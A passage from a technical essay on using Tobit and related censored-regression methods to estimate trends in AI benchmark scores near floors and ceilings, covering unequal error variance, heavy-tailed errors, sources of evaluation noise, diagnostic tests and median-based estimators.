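| Share at the floor | Penalised least squares | Least squares given the five relevant variables | Penalised Tobit | Buckley–James |
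|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 2.37 | 2.10 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| 1/4 | 3.24 | 2.79 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 1/2 | 3.84 | 3.45 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

In all 30 settings, the least-squares methods had nearly double the error of the methods that allowed for censoring, or more. When half the outcomes were at the floor, their error was about five times that of the best Tobit method. Information about which variables mattered reduced the least-squares error only a little.

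Part of this gap arises because the new outcomes also had a floor, and a straight line still predicts values below it. Prediction error is therefore an imperfect guide to errors in a slope. But penalised least squares also estimated the coefficients much less accurately than penalised Tobit. With half the outcomes at the floor, the absolute errors in the coefficients added up to 8.26 for least squares and 2.24 for Tobit.

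The Buckley–James method replaces censored values with averages estimated from the data, without assuming normal errors. It did almost as well as Tobit in these settings, which suggests that most of the improvement came from simply accounting for the limit. Tobit had an advantage because Jacobson and Zou simulated normal errors, which Tobit assumes. The three simulation studies from psychology and medicine did the same, and in all four studies the analyst knew exactly where the limits were. These results are good evidence that Tobit works when its assumptions hold, but they can't show how well it would do on benchmark scores that violate them.

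### Detecting an acceleration in synthetic AI data

The closest test in AI comes from Ho and colleagues, whose method combines many benchmarks using a logistic curve rather than Tobit regression. To test how soon it would detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress, they simulated models whose capability rose by about 0.55 units a year until a chosen date and then two, four or eight times as fast. In one example, they generated 600 models and 30 benchmarks over ten years and tested each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They added normally distributed noise to the scores and kept only those within certain bounds, such as 5% to 95%.

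They then estimated each model's capability from its scores and fitted a line with one bend through the frontier models. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a large enough factor.

With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months when all models accelerated. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

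But the method also produced many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. This makes its quick detection less impressive, because a method that is prone to reporting accelerations will also report real ones sooner.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has recently doubled in speed, and assumes the method would certainly detect such a change. With a false-alarm rate of 38%, an alarm raises that probability to only about 23%. Ho and colleagues reasonably recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

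Their simulation used bounds that removed scores at the floor and ceiling, so it can't show whether a Tobit likelihood would have raised fewer false alarms, or whether scores clustered at a ceiling would have hidden a real acceleration.

### A test with real benchmark scores

A direct test of Tobit on AI data would start with a benchmark with scores for many models, restricted to the period when nearly all scores were between about 10% and 90%. The trend in these original scores would serve as the truth. The analyst would then impose artificial limits, fit each method to the altered scores, and see how closely it recovered that trend.

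To illustrate the procedure, suppose seven models released at half-year intervals score 15%, 22%, 36%, 41%, 58%, 63% and 75%. We impose a ceiling of 50%, so the last three scores become 50%. We then fit three trends.

| Method | Slope per half-year, complete scores | Slope per half-year, capped scores |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 10.1 points | 6.3 points |
| Tobit with the ceiling at 50% | 10.1 points | 9.4 points |
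| Logistic curve with the ceiling at 50% for the capped scores | 0.46 log-odds | 1.07 log-odds |

The least squares slope falls by 38% and the Tobit slope by 7%. The logistic slope more than doubles, mainly because its units have changed. A score of 41% is a little below the middle of a scale that ends at 100%, but close to the top of one that ends at 50%. Raw slopes are therefore not a fair way to compare the logistic method with the other two.

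A better measure would be the ratio of later growth to earlier growth. The analyst would use each method to fit a trend with a bend at the middle date, then compare the ratio from the altered scores with the ratio from the complete ones. This would show directly whether a method produces a false slowdown. The comparison requires some interior scores after the bend. The seven-model example has none, so no method could estimate its later growth.

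The result could depend on how the analyst creates the limits. Capping scores at 50% produces the sharp limit that Tobit assumes. Real saturation is less sharp, and in an earlier example Tobit lost most of its advantage when saturated models scored 97% instead of 100%. The analyst should therefore also create a ceiling by keeping only the benchmark's easier tasks, and a floor by keeping only the harder ones, which requires results for individual tasks. The analyst should judge difficulty from a separate group of models or from human completion times, because otherwise tasks that the tested models solved by luck would count as easy.

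An analyst could test each method repeatedly on one benchmark by drawing 1,000 random samples of 30 models and varying the score limits so that 10%, 30% or 50% of scores reach them. The results for each method should include the average error, its spread, how often a 95% interval contains the trend from the complete scores, and how often the fit fails to produce a finite slope. If the samples were independent and the true coverage rate were 95%, the measured rate would have a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. But samples from the same benchmark overlap, so the test would need to be repeated on other benchmarks.

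Tobit should easily beat least squares on the capped scores. It is harder to predict whether Tobit will also beat the logistic curve on the easy-task and hard-task versions, and this second comparison should guide the choice of method for real benchmarks.

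## What happens when the spread of errors changes?

The standard Tobit model assumes that every error has the same standard deviation, s. If the true spread differs between observations (*heteroskedasticity*), the estimated slope can be wrong no matter how much data the analyst collects. In Wang and Li's simulations, Tobit performed well when people's abilities became more spread out from the first test to the second, but only because it estimated a separate spread for each test.

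### How the spread enters the average score

Ordinary regression on uncensored data doesn't have this problem. If we could observe latent capability directly, its average at time t would be a + bt whether the errors were small or large, because positive and negative errors cancel on average. Least squares would converge to the right slope, although the usual standard errors would be wrong and the noisiest observations would get too much weight.

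A floor stops the errors from cancelling. An AI model that is unusually weak for its date can't score below 0, while an unusually strong one gets the full benefit of its strength. With a latent mean of m = a + bt and a floor at 0, the expected score is

m Φ(m/s) + s φ(m/s)

When scores are floored or saturated, a change in the spread of errors (s) alters the average score even if average capability (m) stays the same. Maddala and Nelson (1975), in *Specification Errors in Limited Dependent Variable Models*, showed that a Tobit fit that ignores unequal variance is therefore biased.

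Suppose two generations of AI models both have a latent mean of −1, one unit below the floor. The standard deviation is 1 in the older generation and 2 in the newer one. The share of models above the floor rises from Φ(−1), or 16%, to Φ(−0.5), or 31%, and the average score rises from 0.08 to 0.40. An analyst who uses only the two shares and assumes a standard deviation of 1 for both generations will conclude that the mean has risen from −1 to −0.5.

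The interior scores are evidence of the mistake. If the mean had risen to −0.5 with the spread unchanged, the newer models above the floor would score 0.64 on average, but they average 1.28. The standard Tobit model can't use this evidence properly because it has only one s for both generations.

The same problem arises in research on hiring. In some studies of discrimination, researchers send employers fictitious applications from two groups with identical qualifications and compare how many from each group get a reply. An employer replies if an applicant seems good enough, so the outcome depends on a threshold. Neumark (2011) explains in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* that if the variance of unobserved productivity differs between the groups, this can produce false evidence of discrimination in either direction.

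### From one biased mean to a biased trend

In 1981 Abbas Arabmazar calculated how large the bias can be, in doctoral work published with Peter Schmidt. The calculation covers the simplest case, a single mean with no trend. Half the observations have a standard deviation of 1 and the other half have a larger or smaller one, but the Tobit fit assumes the same standard deviation for all of them. The table gives the values the estimate approaches in a very large sample when the second half has a standard deviation of 2.

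| True mean | Share of scores at the floor | Tobit estimate of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 1.03 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.05 |
| −1 | 77% | −1.31 |
| −2 | 91% | −2.81 |

Solving the equations again for a true mean of −1 gives an estimate of −1.34 instead of −1.31, which makes no practical difference. The estimate is too low because two-thirds of the scores above the floor come from the half with the wider spread. This raises the fitted standard deviation to 1.83, well above the average of 1.5. With a spread that wide, the mean has to be lower to keep 77% of the scores at the floor.

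The bias grows quickly with the difference in spread. For a true mean of −1, the estimate is −1.13 if the second standard deviation is 1.5, and −2.79 if it is 5. Arabmazar conjectured that moderate heteroskedasticity, such as variances that differ by a factor of two, would do little harm unless more than half of the observations were at the limit. A factor of two in variance is a factor of only 1.4 in standard deviation, so all the cases in the table are more severe. Michael Hurd had earlier found much larger biases in samples that leave out the limit observations.

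A trend depends on the difference between earlier and later means, and errors in a difference can be larger than errors in one overall mean. In *The Effect of Ignoring Heteroscedasticity on Estimates of the Tobit Model*, Brown and Moffitt (1983) compared two groups with different error variances. They found that the Tobit estimates of the two means are biased in opposite directions, so the biases add up when one mean is subtracted from the other. Tobit is sometimes more biased than least squares.

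Suppose a standard Tobit regression estimates a separate mean for each of the two generations of AI models but one standard deviation for both. In a very large sample with equal numbers of each generation, the estimated standard deviation is 1.71. That is too large for the older generation, which lowers its estimated mean to −1.84, and too small for the newer one, which raises its estimated mean to −0.77. The estimated gain is therefore 1.07, although the true gain is zero. The next table repeats the calculation for other latent means, keeping the standard deviations at 1 and 2.

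| Latent mean of both generations | Share at the floor, older and newer | False gain, least squares | False gain, Tobit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% and 31% | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 50% and 50% | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| −1 | 84% and 69% | 0.31 | 1.07 |

Tobit does better than least squares when most scores are interior, slightly worse when half are at the floor, and much worse when most are at the floor. The middle row shows why Arabmazar's figures can't be applied directly to trends. With half the scores at the floor, the error in the single mean was 0.05, but the error in the difference between the two means is 0.49. If the variances differ by a factor of two instead of four, the false gain in that row shrinks to 0.20, still a fifth of the older generation's standard deviation.

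The bias reverses at a ceiling. If both generations were one unit above the ceiling and the spread doubled, Tobit would estimate a fall of 1.07. A widening spread therefore exaggerates progress on a benchmark that most models fail and understates it on one that most models have mastered. A narrowing spread does the opposite. There is no simple correction because, as Brown and Moffitt also found, the bias doesn't rise or fall steadily with the true difference.

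### Sampling error and the size of the test

In AI evaluation, the easiest source of unequal variance to calculate is the limited number of questions. The textbook formula, which Akhtar and colleagues adapted for their saturation index, gives a score with an expected value of p on n questions a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 questions, this is 0.05 for a model that averages 50%, but only 0.014 for one that averages 98%.

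*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) checked this kind of formula against question-level results for more than 100,000 pairs of language models. On most tests, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores on the same questions was close to the standard error the formula gives for one model's score.

Wang divides the total variance into two parts. One comes from the choice of questions, since an equally good set might have been easier or harder for the model. The other comes from the model's answers, which can vary when it tries the same question again. Repeating a test with the same questions measures only the second part.

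Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured that part on SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems. They tested three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings per model, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times. A *scaffold* is the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions, and temperature controls how random the model's output is. One model, Devstral-2, averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points between runs. The formula gives 2.2 points, which is too high because, as in METR's repeated runs, a model nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others.

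Across the twelve combinations, the standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. With only ten runs each, much of that variation could be chance. The difference between scaffolds is more convincing, with standard deviations of 1.4 to 1.8 points for one and 0.7 to 1.6 for the other. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, didn't make the scores more stable.

Two other studies help to explain where such noise arises. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, measured its noise with a mid-range model, chosen because variation was expected to show up there. Over five runs, the model passed 15 of 32 test cases every time and failed one every time, so all the variation came from the other 16. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in business software, found the most variation on complex tasks that span several applications and the least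 on simple ones. Each additional decision gives two runs another chance to diverge, so if benchmarks continue to move towards longer tasks, that alone may make scores noisier.

Test sizes also vary widely. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed nine benchmarks from a public leaderboard for AI agents, ranging from 33 to 307 tasks. One was a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. By the formula, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 7 points on that version and 2.2 points on the full 500 tasks. Combining scores from both versions would mix measurements whose error variances differ by a factor of ten.

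How much the changing spread of errors matters for a trend depends on how much models of the same date differ in capability. Suppose their latent capabilities have a standard deviation of 0.10. The total standard deviation, which is the square root of the sum of the capability and sampling variances, is then 0.112 at a score of 50% on 100 questions and 0.101 at 98%, a negligible difference. If capability has a standard deviation of only 0.03, as it might among the leading models, the totals are 0.058 and 0.033, and the variances differ by a factor of about three.

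### Tools, budgets and developers

Larger tests can't remove the variation that comes from scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues estimated how closely the rankings of the same models on the same tasks would match between two scaffolds, where 1 is a perfect match. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on one web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on a benchmark about reproducing scientific results, though the first is very uncertain (0.004 to 0.58). Even unlimited similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10.

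In a smaller experiment, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models with four scaffolds on 15 simulated customer-service tasks. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 0.267, or four tasks. But with one attempt per task, noise alone could move a score by 0.133, or two tasks, so the experiment gives only a rough estimate of the scaffold's effect.

Public records often mix these conditions. According to Epoch AI, each score on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, is for a model combined with an agent tool, and some tools adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways an evaluator can't see or correct. The benchmark also changes. Version 4.0 gives agents eight hours per task and produces fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, which its maintainers say reduces measurement noise. A trend that spans both versions would therefore have a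 different error variance before and after the change.

The amount of computation that evaluators allow can affect newer models' scores more than older models'. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute tested up to twelve models on seven difficult benchmarks. They allowed the models many more tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, than evaluators usually do. They report that newer generations usually reach higher scores at large token budgets, and that tests with a fixed budget may increasingly understate the best models' capabilities.

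Differences in test budget can change the spread of scores as well as the average. Suppose half the published scores come from tests with a small budget and half from tests with a large one. If a model gains 2 points from the larger budget, the budget difference gives its scores a standard deviation of 1 point. If it gains 20 points, the standard deviation is 10. If newer models gain more, their recorded scores will be more spread out even if their underlying capabilities are not.

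Reasoning modes add a similar choice. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), switching on reasoning raised the overall score of 44 model configurations by a median of 4.5 points, but the effect varied widely between models. It also raised the share of answers cut off by the output limit from 3% to 17%, and changing that limit could change the models' ranking. Older models without a reasoning mode don't have this source of variation.

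Differences between developers may also grow or shrink over time. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 open models on a public leaderboard. The identity of the contributor accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, and contributors also differed in how much their models improved with size. If each contributor has its own starting level u and its own gain v per unit of log size x, and the two are uncorrelated, the variance between contributors is

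Var(u) + x² Var(v)

This changes with x, so the spread between contributors would shift as typical models became larger. Many of these entries were modified versions of a few base models, so the 9% figure may not apply to the leading labs. A Tobit analyst needs to know the spread around a capability trend year by year, and none of these studies measures it. They give good reasons to doubt that the spread is constant, but they don't establish whether it is growing.

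### Letting the spread vary

An analyst can avoid some of the variation. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations across a wide range of matched budgets, and an analyst can also restrict the data to one scaffold and one benchmark version. This leaves fewer scores, but their errors are more alike.

The remaining variation can go into the model. One option gives the standard deviation an equation of its own:

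ln(s) = c + dt

The logarithm keeps s positive, and d is the rate at which the spread grows. If d were 0.35 a year, the spread would double about every two years. Setting d to zero gives the ordinary Tobit model. *Heteroscedastic Tobit Regression*, the documentation for an R package, describes this kind of model for data with a floor at zero. The likelihood has the same factors as before, except that each score's own standard deviation replaces the common s.

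In the example with two generations, this model would recover a mean of −1 for both generations in a large sample, because it could fit the newer generation's high interior scores with a wider spread. This requires interior scores from both early and late models. If every late model is at the ceiling, the data can't distinguish a high mean with a wide spread from a lower mean with a narrow one.

Another option uses what the analyst already knows about sampling error. If w is the standard deviation of capability among models of the same date, and a test has n questions, the total variance for a model with an expected score of p is

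s² = w² + p(1 − p)/n

Only w has to be estimated. The expected score p should come from the fitted trend instead of the recorded score, because a recorded score of 0 would make the calculated sampling error zero whether the benchmark had ten questions or a thousand.

Suppose w is 0.05, the trend predicts 0.10, and the model scores 0. On a test with 33 questions, the total standard deviation is 0.072 and the probability of a floor score is 8.3%. On a test with 307 questions, they are 0.053 and 2.9%. A zero on the longer test is therefore stronger evidence that the trend line is too high, but the equal-variance model would treat the two zeros alike.

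These probabilities assume that sampling error follows a bell curve, which isn't true near a limit. An exact calculation first draws a success rate for the model and then a number of correct answers. It gives about 11% for the short test and 2.7% for the long one, so the bell curve is adequate for 307 questions but not for 33. Hardy, Azam and colleagues avoid the approximation by modelling each right or wrong answer directly, because they consider it particularly misleading near floors and ceilings. For a score of k out of n, the corresponding likelihood factor in a trend model is

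∫ C(n, k) × G(x)^k × (1 − G(x))^(n − k) × (1/w) φ((x − a − bt)/w) dx

where x is latent capability and G is the link function. The integral averages the binomial probability of the count over the capabilities that a model released at time t might have. This is no longer a Tobit model, but it handles test size correctly. It still assumes that w is constant unless the analyst gives w an equation too.

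An analyst who doesn't want to specify how the variance changes can use a different estimator, such as the one in *Symmetrically Trimmed Least Squares Estimation for Tobit Models* (Powell, 1983), which remains consistent when the variance changes in an unknown way.

### Testing for equal variance

A *Lagrange multiplier test* checks whether the spread changes with time and requires fitting only the ordinary Tobit model. The analyst then calculates how fast the log-likelihood would rise if the spread were allowed to change. Arabmazar derived a test of this kind for Tobit, with the variance as a linear function of chosen variables. The version below uses the equation for ln(s).

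Each score pulls the estimate of ln(s) up or down. If the fitted trend predicts m, the pulls are

- floor: (m/s) φ(m/s)/Φ(−m/s)
- interior: ((y − m)/s)² − 1
- ceiling: ((1 − m)/s) φ((m − 1)/s)/Φ((m − 1)/s)

An interior score exactly on the line has a pull of −1, which favours a narrower spread, and one two standard deviations away has a pull of 3, which favours a wider one. A floor score has a pull of 4.7 if the prediction is two standard deviations above the floor, because such a score is unlikely, but only −0.1 if the prediction is two standard deviations below it.

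The pulls add up to zero at the best equal-variance fit, but if the spread is growing, the early pulls will be mostly negative and the late ones mostly positive. The test multiplies each pull by its model's release date and adds up the results. It then squares the total and divides by the total's variance, adjusted for having estimated a, b and s from the same data. If the spread is constant, the result exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of large samples.

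A *likelihood ratio test* fits both models and doubles the difference between their log-likelihoods. *Heteroscedasticity in Broiler Meat Expenditure Pattern Estimation* (Huang, Raunikar and Tyan, 1986) applied it to a survey of 1,645 households in the western United States, about half of which had bought no chicken during the survey week. The standard deviation was allowed to depend on all 14 household characteristics in the model. The test statistic was 57.26, far above the 1% threshold of 29.14, so the paper rejected equal variance.

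Most of the estimated effects changed only moderately, and none changed sign. But the effect of each additional child aged five or under on latent spending rose from $0.57 to $0.81 a week, and that of each woman over 35 rose from $0.70 to $0.97. These increases of about 40% are larger than one might expect from Arabmazar's conjecture, since almost exactly half the observations were zeros. The study can't show which estimates are closer to the truth.

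Benchmark studies have far fewer observations. Suppose 30 models are spaced evenly over a period in which the standard deviation doubles, and none of them scores at the floor or ceiling. A test at the 5% level would detect the change only about a third of the time. With 100 models, it would detect it about 80% of the time. Scores at the floor or ceiling would usually make detection harder, because they contain less information about the spread. Finding no change in a few dozen scores is therefore weak evidence that the variance is constant. It would be safer to fit the trend three times, assuming that the spread halves, stays constant or doubles over the period, and to report all three slopes.

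A positive result can be misleading too. If the true trend is curved, a straight line will miss some scores by a wide margin, which can look like a change in spread. A wrong ceiling can have the same effect. In *The Effect of and a Test for Misspecification in the Censored-Normal Model*, Nelson proposed a general test that doesn't require the analyst to specify how the model might be wrong. Huang and colleagues point out that such a test can show that the model is wrong but not whether unequal variance is the cause.

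## What happens when errors are not normal?

The Tobit model assumes that errors are normally distributed with equal variance. If the errors are not normal, Tobit estimates are generally inconsistent, unlike those of ordinary regression on uncensored data. The textbook chapter *Censoring and Selection* calls normality an important assumption that is difficult to justify.

### The part of the distribution below the floor

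Tobit regression uses a normal curve to estimate the part of the distribution below the floor. The curve's centre and width are fitted to the interior scores and the share of scores at the floor. If the true distribution has a different shape, the estimated part is wrong, and that part grows as more scores fall to the floor.

Suppose latent capability has a mean of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 1, with the floor at 0. The AI models fall into two groups with the same mean, but the standard deviation is 0.58 for 82% of them and 2 for the other 18%. Only 13% of all models then score above the floor, with an average score of 0.78, and nearly half of these come from the smaller, more variable group. A normal distribution with the same overall mean and standard deviation would put 21% above the floor, with an average score of 0.57.

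The Tobit fit therefore has to match both the small share of models above the floor and their high scores, which requires a wider curve centred further down. In a very large sample, the estimated standard deviation is 1.74 and the estimated mean is −1.98. This curve puts almost the right share of models above the floor but describes the models below it very inaccurately.

The example comes from calculations in *Estimating Contaminated Limited Dependent Variable Models*, where Arellano and Bover (1986) mixed two bell curves with the same mean and different widths. The mixture has *heavy tails*, meaning more extreme values than a single bell curve with the same variance. Kurtosis, the usual measure of heavy tails, is the average fourth power of the errors divided by the square of their variance, and it equals 3 for a bell curve. The table gives the error in Tobit's estimate of the mean, in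 standard deviations.

| True mean | Share above the floor | Kurtosis twice normal | Three times normal | Four times normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 71–73% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| −0.4 | 27–29% | −0.30 | −0.41 | −0.48 |
| −0.8 | 12–15% | −0.75 | −1.18 | −1.45 |
| −1.2 | 6–8% | −1.29 | −2.34 | −3.18 |

Even very heavy-tailed errors have little effect on Tobit estimates when half the scores are at the floor, but they can throw the estimates off by more than a standard deviation when seven-eighths are.

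Two earlier studies had reached similar conclusions with other distributions. Goldberger (1983) considered truncated data with a known standard deviation. The bias was negligible when few observations were missing and substantial when less than 15% of the population remained. Arabmazar and Schmidt (1982) considered both truncated and censored data and estimated the standard deviation too, as an analyst would have to. They found much larger biases in truncated data than in censored data. In Arellano and Bover's figures, with a true mean of 0 and kurtosis three times normal, the error is −0.10 if the scores at the floor stay in the data and −13.28 if they are missing.

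Non-normal errors can also make the estimated mean too high. Suppose the models form two equal groups, one averaging 0 and the other −1.6, each with a standard deviation of 0.6. The overall mean and standard deviation are again −0.8 and 1, but Tobit now estimates a mean of −0.51. An analyst who suspects non-normal errors therefore can't tell whether to raise or lower the estimate without knowing how the errors depart from normality.

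### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

A trend depends on differences between dates, so bias that affects the estimates for all dates equally would cancel out. Bias from non-normal errors can partly cancel in this way. Suppose an older generation of AI models has a mean of −1 and a newer one a mean of 0. Errors in both follow a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 1. With equal numbers of each generation, Tobit estimates the means as −1.22 and −0.08. The estimated gain is therefore 1.14 instead of 1, an error of 0.14, compared with 0.22 for the older generation's mean.

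The cancellation is more striking further below the floor. If the true means are −2 and −1, Tobit estimates them as −2.93 and −1.76. Both estimates are too low by more than three-quarters of a standard deviation, yet the estimated gain is 1.17, compared with a true gain of 1.

But the cancellation requires the errors to have the same shape at both dates, so a stable shape matters more for a trend than a normal one. Suppose both generations have a mean of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 1, but the older one follows a bell curve and the newer one the mixture of steady and erratic models. Tobit then estimates means of −1.12 and −1.44, a decline of 0.32 standard deviations, although only the shape has changed. At a ceiling, the same change of shape would produce a false gain.

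Correlation between the errors of successive models is less harmful, because Tobit estimates stay consistent despite it. Nelson (1981) credits Lung-Fei Lee with the proof in a footnote to *A Test for Misspecification in the Censored Normal Model*. Robinson (1982), *On the asymptotic properties of estimators of models containing limited dependent variables*, also covers serial correlation, as well as the covariance matrix of the estimates, which is used to compute standard errors.

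When errors are correlated, the slope estimate is still consistent, but the usual standard errors are wrong because they assume independence. If each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before it, and the correlation fades geometrically, the true standard error of a slope fitted to a long series of interior scores is about 1.7 times the usual one. The usual confidence intervals would then be a little over half as wide as they should be.

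### Why AI models might not follow a bell curve

Bell curves arise when many small, independent influences add up. Some influences on benchmark scores are large and either present or absent, such as additional training after a model's initial pre-training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, compared models before and after such training. On MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, pre-trained models scored close to the best that further-trained models achieved with the same amount of computation. On difficult mathematics and on following instructions, they scored far below that level. A data set with both kinds of model could therefore have two clusters of errors on the mathematics test but only one on the knowledge test.

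Mixing reasoning models with other models may have a similar effect. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, o3-mini scores 2.29 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 2.22, both with extended reasoning. GPT-4.5, a much larger model without extended reasoning, scores 2.09. All three came out within about a month of each other in early 2025, yet GPT-4.5 trails the other two by roughly three to four months of frontier progress. Three models are too few to establish that there are two clusters, but they show how a trend line could pass between two kinds of model without fitting either.

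Specialisation gives the error distributions of individual benchmarks longer tails. Ho and colleagues see the unexpectedly high scores of Claude models on SWE-bench Verified as weak evidence that developers optimise for different things. If only a few developers concentrate on programming, their models will form an upper tail on programming benchmarks with no matching lower tail.

Chance during training might also separate models into groups. If a skill worth 30 points on a benchmark appeared in half of all training runs, identical recipes with different random seeds would produce a score distribution with two peaks 30 points apart. Developers normally release one run of a large model, so we can't tell from public scores how often this happens. Abrupt gains are easier to see. On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored roughly twice as high as three other recent models. A lead that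 large is consistent with a long upper tail, though four scores are too few to determine the shape of a distribution.

Training on material that resembles the test would raise some models' scores and leave others unchanged. Ho and colleagues looked for this by dividing recent benchmarks into nine for which a leading developer had published a score and ten for which none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first set, equivalent to two to three months of frontier progress. Random divisions often produced differences nearly as large (the average p-value was 0.22). Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence that contamination had inflated frontier models' scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. These results make a large general effect unlikely, but a handful of heavily tuned models could still create a tail in the error distribution without moving the average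 much.

Selective release can skew the errors even if training produces normally distributed ones. If developers released only models above the trend, the errors of released models would follow the upper half of the bell curve. Their average would be 0.8 standard deviations above the true trend, and they would have a long upper tail and no lower one. In uncensored data, the slope estimate would still be unbiased if this practice never changed, but a developer that became more selective halfway through the period would appear to have made faster progress.

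Analysts also select among scores. When a model had scores from several evaluation settings, Ho and colleagues kept the highest. If the scores vary independently around the same average with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of four will average about 3 points higher than a single score. A trend fitted to older models with one score each and newer models with four would include those 3 points as progress.

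### What the residuals show

Ho and colleagues tested whether their residuals, the differences between fitted and observed values, were normally distributed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test didn't reject normality (p ≈ 0.81), but the Shapiro–Wilk, Anderson–Darling and Jarque–Bera tests did.

These results are compatible because the tests respond to different features. Kolmogorov–Smirnov uses the largest gap between the residuals' cumulative distribution and the bell curve's, which is usually near the middle. Anderson–Darling gives extra weight to the tails, and Jarque–Bera uses only skewness and kurtosis. Shapiro–Wilk compares the sorted residuals with the values expected from a bell curve, so extreme residuals affect it strongly. The most likely explanation is that the residuals are close to normal in the middle but not in the tails.

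Jarque–Bera can reject normality even when the departure is small. If the tests used all 1,324 scores, it would reject symmetric residuals at the 5% level once their kurtosis was 11% above normal, whereas the mixtures in the table above have kurtosis at least twice normal. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov result also points to a mild departure. With 1,324 residuals, a p-value of 0.81 implies that the largest gap between their cumulative distribution and the normal one is about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 6 to 8 points for the mixtures with kurtosis two and three times normal.

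This is moderately reassuring for a benchmark with many interior scores. It is much weaker evidence about a saturated one, because residuals from recorded scores can't show the shape of the error distribution beyond the limit. Ho and colleagues describe the assumption of normal noise as a limitation and say that a more careful analysis would model the structure of the noise.

Nelson offers a test designed for censored data. In the simplest case, with no trend, it compares two estimates of the share of scores above the floor. One is the actual share, P. The other is Φ(m/s), the share implied by the Tobit estimates of the mean and standard deviation. If the model is right, both approach the same value as the data grow. The test statistic for N scores is

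N × (P − Φ(m/s))² / V

where V is N times the difference between the sampling variances of the two estimates. If the model is right, this exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of large samples. For a trend, the test compares the average score, and the average of score times release date, with the values that the fitted model implies.

The test has to detect small differences. In the example with steady and erratic models, the fitted curve's mean is wrong by more than a standard deviation, yet the curve implies that 12.7% of models score above the floor, close to the actual 13.1%.

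Nelson simulated samples in which half the observations had twice the standard deviation of the other half. When nothing in the data identifies the two halves, the errors are effectively heavy-tailed, with kurtosis 36% above that of a normal distribution. The true mean was half a standard deviation below the floor, and Tobit's estimate of it was too low by 0.16. The test detected the problem in 12% of samples of 100, 24% of samples of 250 and 46% of samples of 500. When the model was correct, it gave a false alarm in 7% of samples of 100. Most benchmarks have fewer than 100 scores, so passing this test would be weak evidence that their errors are normal.

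### Fitting the median

An analyst can also use a method that doesn't assume the errors follow a bell curve. *Least Absolute Deviations Estimation for the Censored Regression Model* (Powell, 1984) proposes one based on the median, which a score limit affects more simply than it affects the mean.

Suppose five models released at the same time have latent capabilities of −0.9, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Their mean is −0.04 and their median is 0.1. With a floor at 0, the recorded scores are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, so the mean rises to 0.18 but the median is still 0.1. Clipping never reverses the order of two models, so the middle model stays in the middle, and the median score is always the median capability after clipping. If the middle model were below the floor, the median score would be 0.

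If errors have a median of zero, the median latent capability at time t is a + bt, and the median score is clip(a + bt). A line that minimises the sum of absolute errors estimates a median, just as one that minimises squared errors estimates a mean. The estimator therefore chooses the a and b that minimise the sum of

|y − clip(a + bt)|

over all scores. Powell's version has a floor only, and the clip function adds the ceiling. The errors can have any shape, and their spread can differ between models, as long as their median is zero at every date.

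This method, like the clipped line fitted by least squares, works well with scores just below the ceiling. In the earlier example with nine releases, it gives the true slope of 0.25 whether the last four models score 1 or 0.97. Changing those scores from 1 to 0.97 roughly halved Tobit's slope.

Using the median loses information near the limits. If five models released together score 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, their median is 1. Every line that is at or above the ceiling on that date predicts this median equally well, so the five scores don't help determine how steep such a line should be. In the worked example, the trend takes two years to rise from the floor to the ceiling, and only models released in those two years help determine the slope. A Tobit regression would still use the scores of 0.8 and 0.9, but this depends on the assumption that they are the lower part of a bell curve.

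Other quantiles can recover some of this information. Clipping affects every percentile in the same way as the median, and Powell, in *Two-Step Quantile Estimation for the Censored Regression Model*, notes that the method extends to quantiles in general. When most models are at the ceiling, an analyst can follow the 20th percentile, which may still lie between the floor and the ceiling. But the 20th-percentile trend describes the weaker models at each date, and it rises at the same rate as the frontier only if the gap between weak and strong models stays constant.

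Khan and Powell also report that, in simulations, these quantile estimators are biased in small samples, in the opposite direction to least squares. On a benchmark with censored scores, least squares usually makes the trend too flat, so the median method would tend to make it too steep. With only 20 or 30 models, an analyst should check the size of this bias by simulation before trusting the slope.

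### Trimming the other tail

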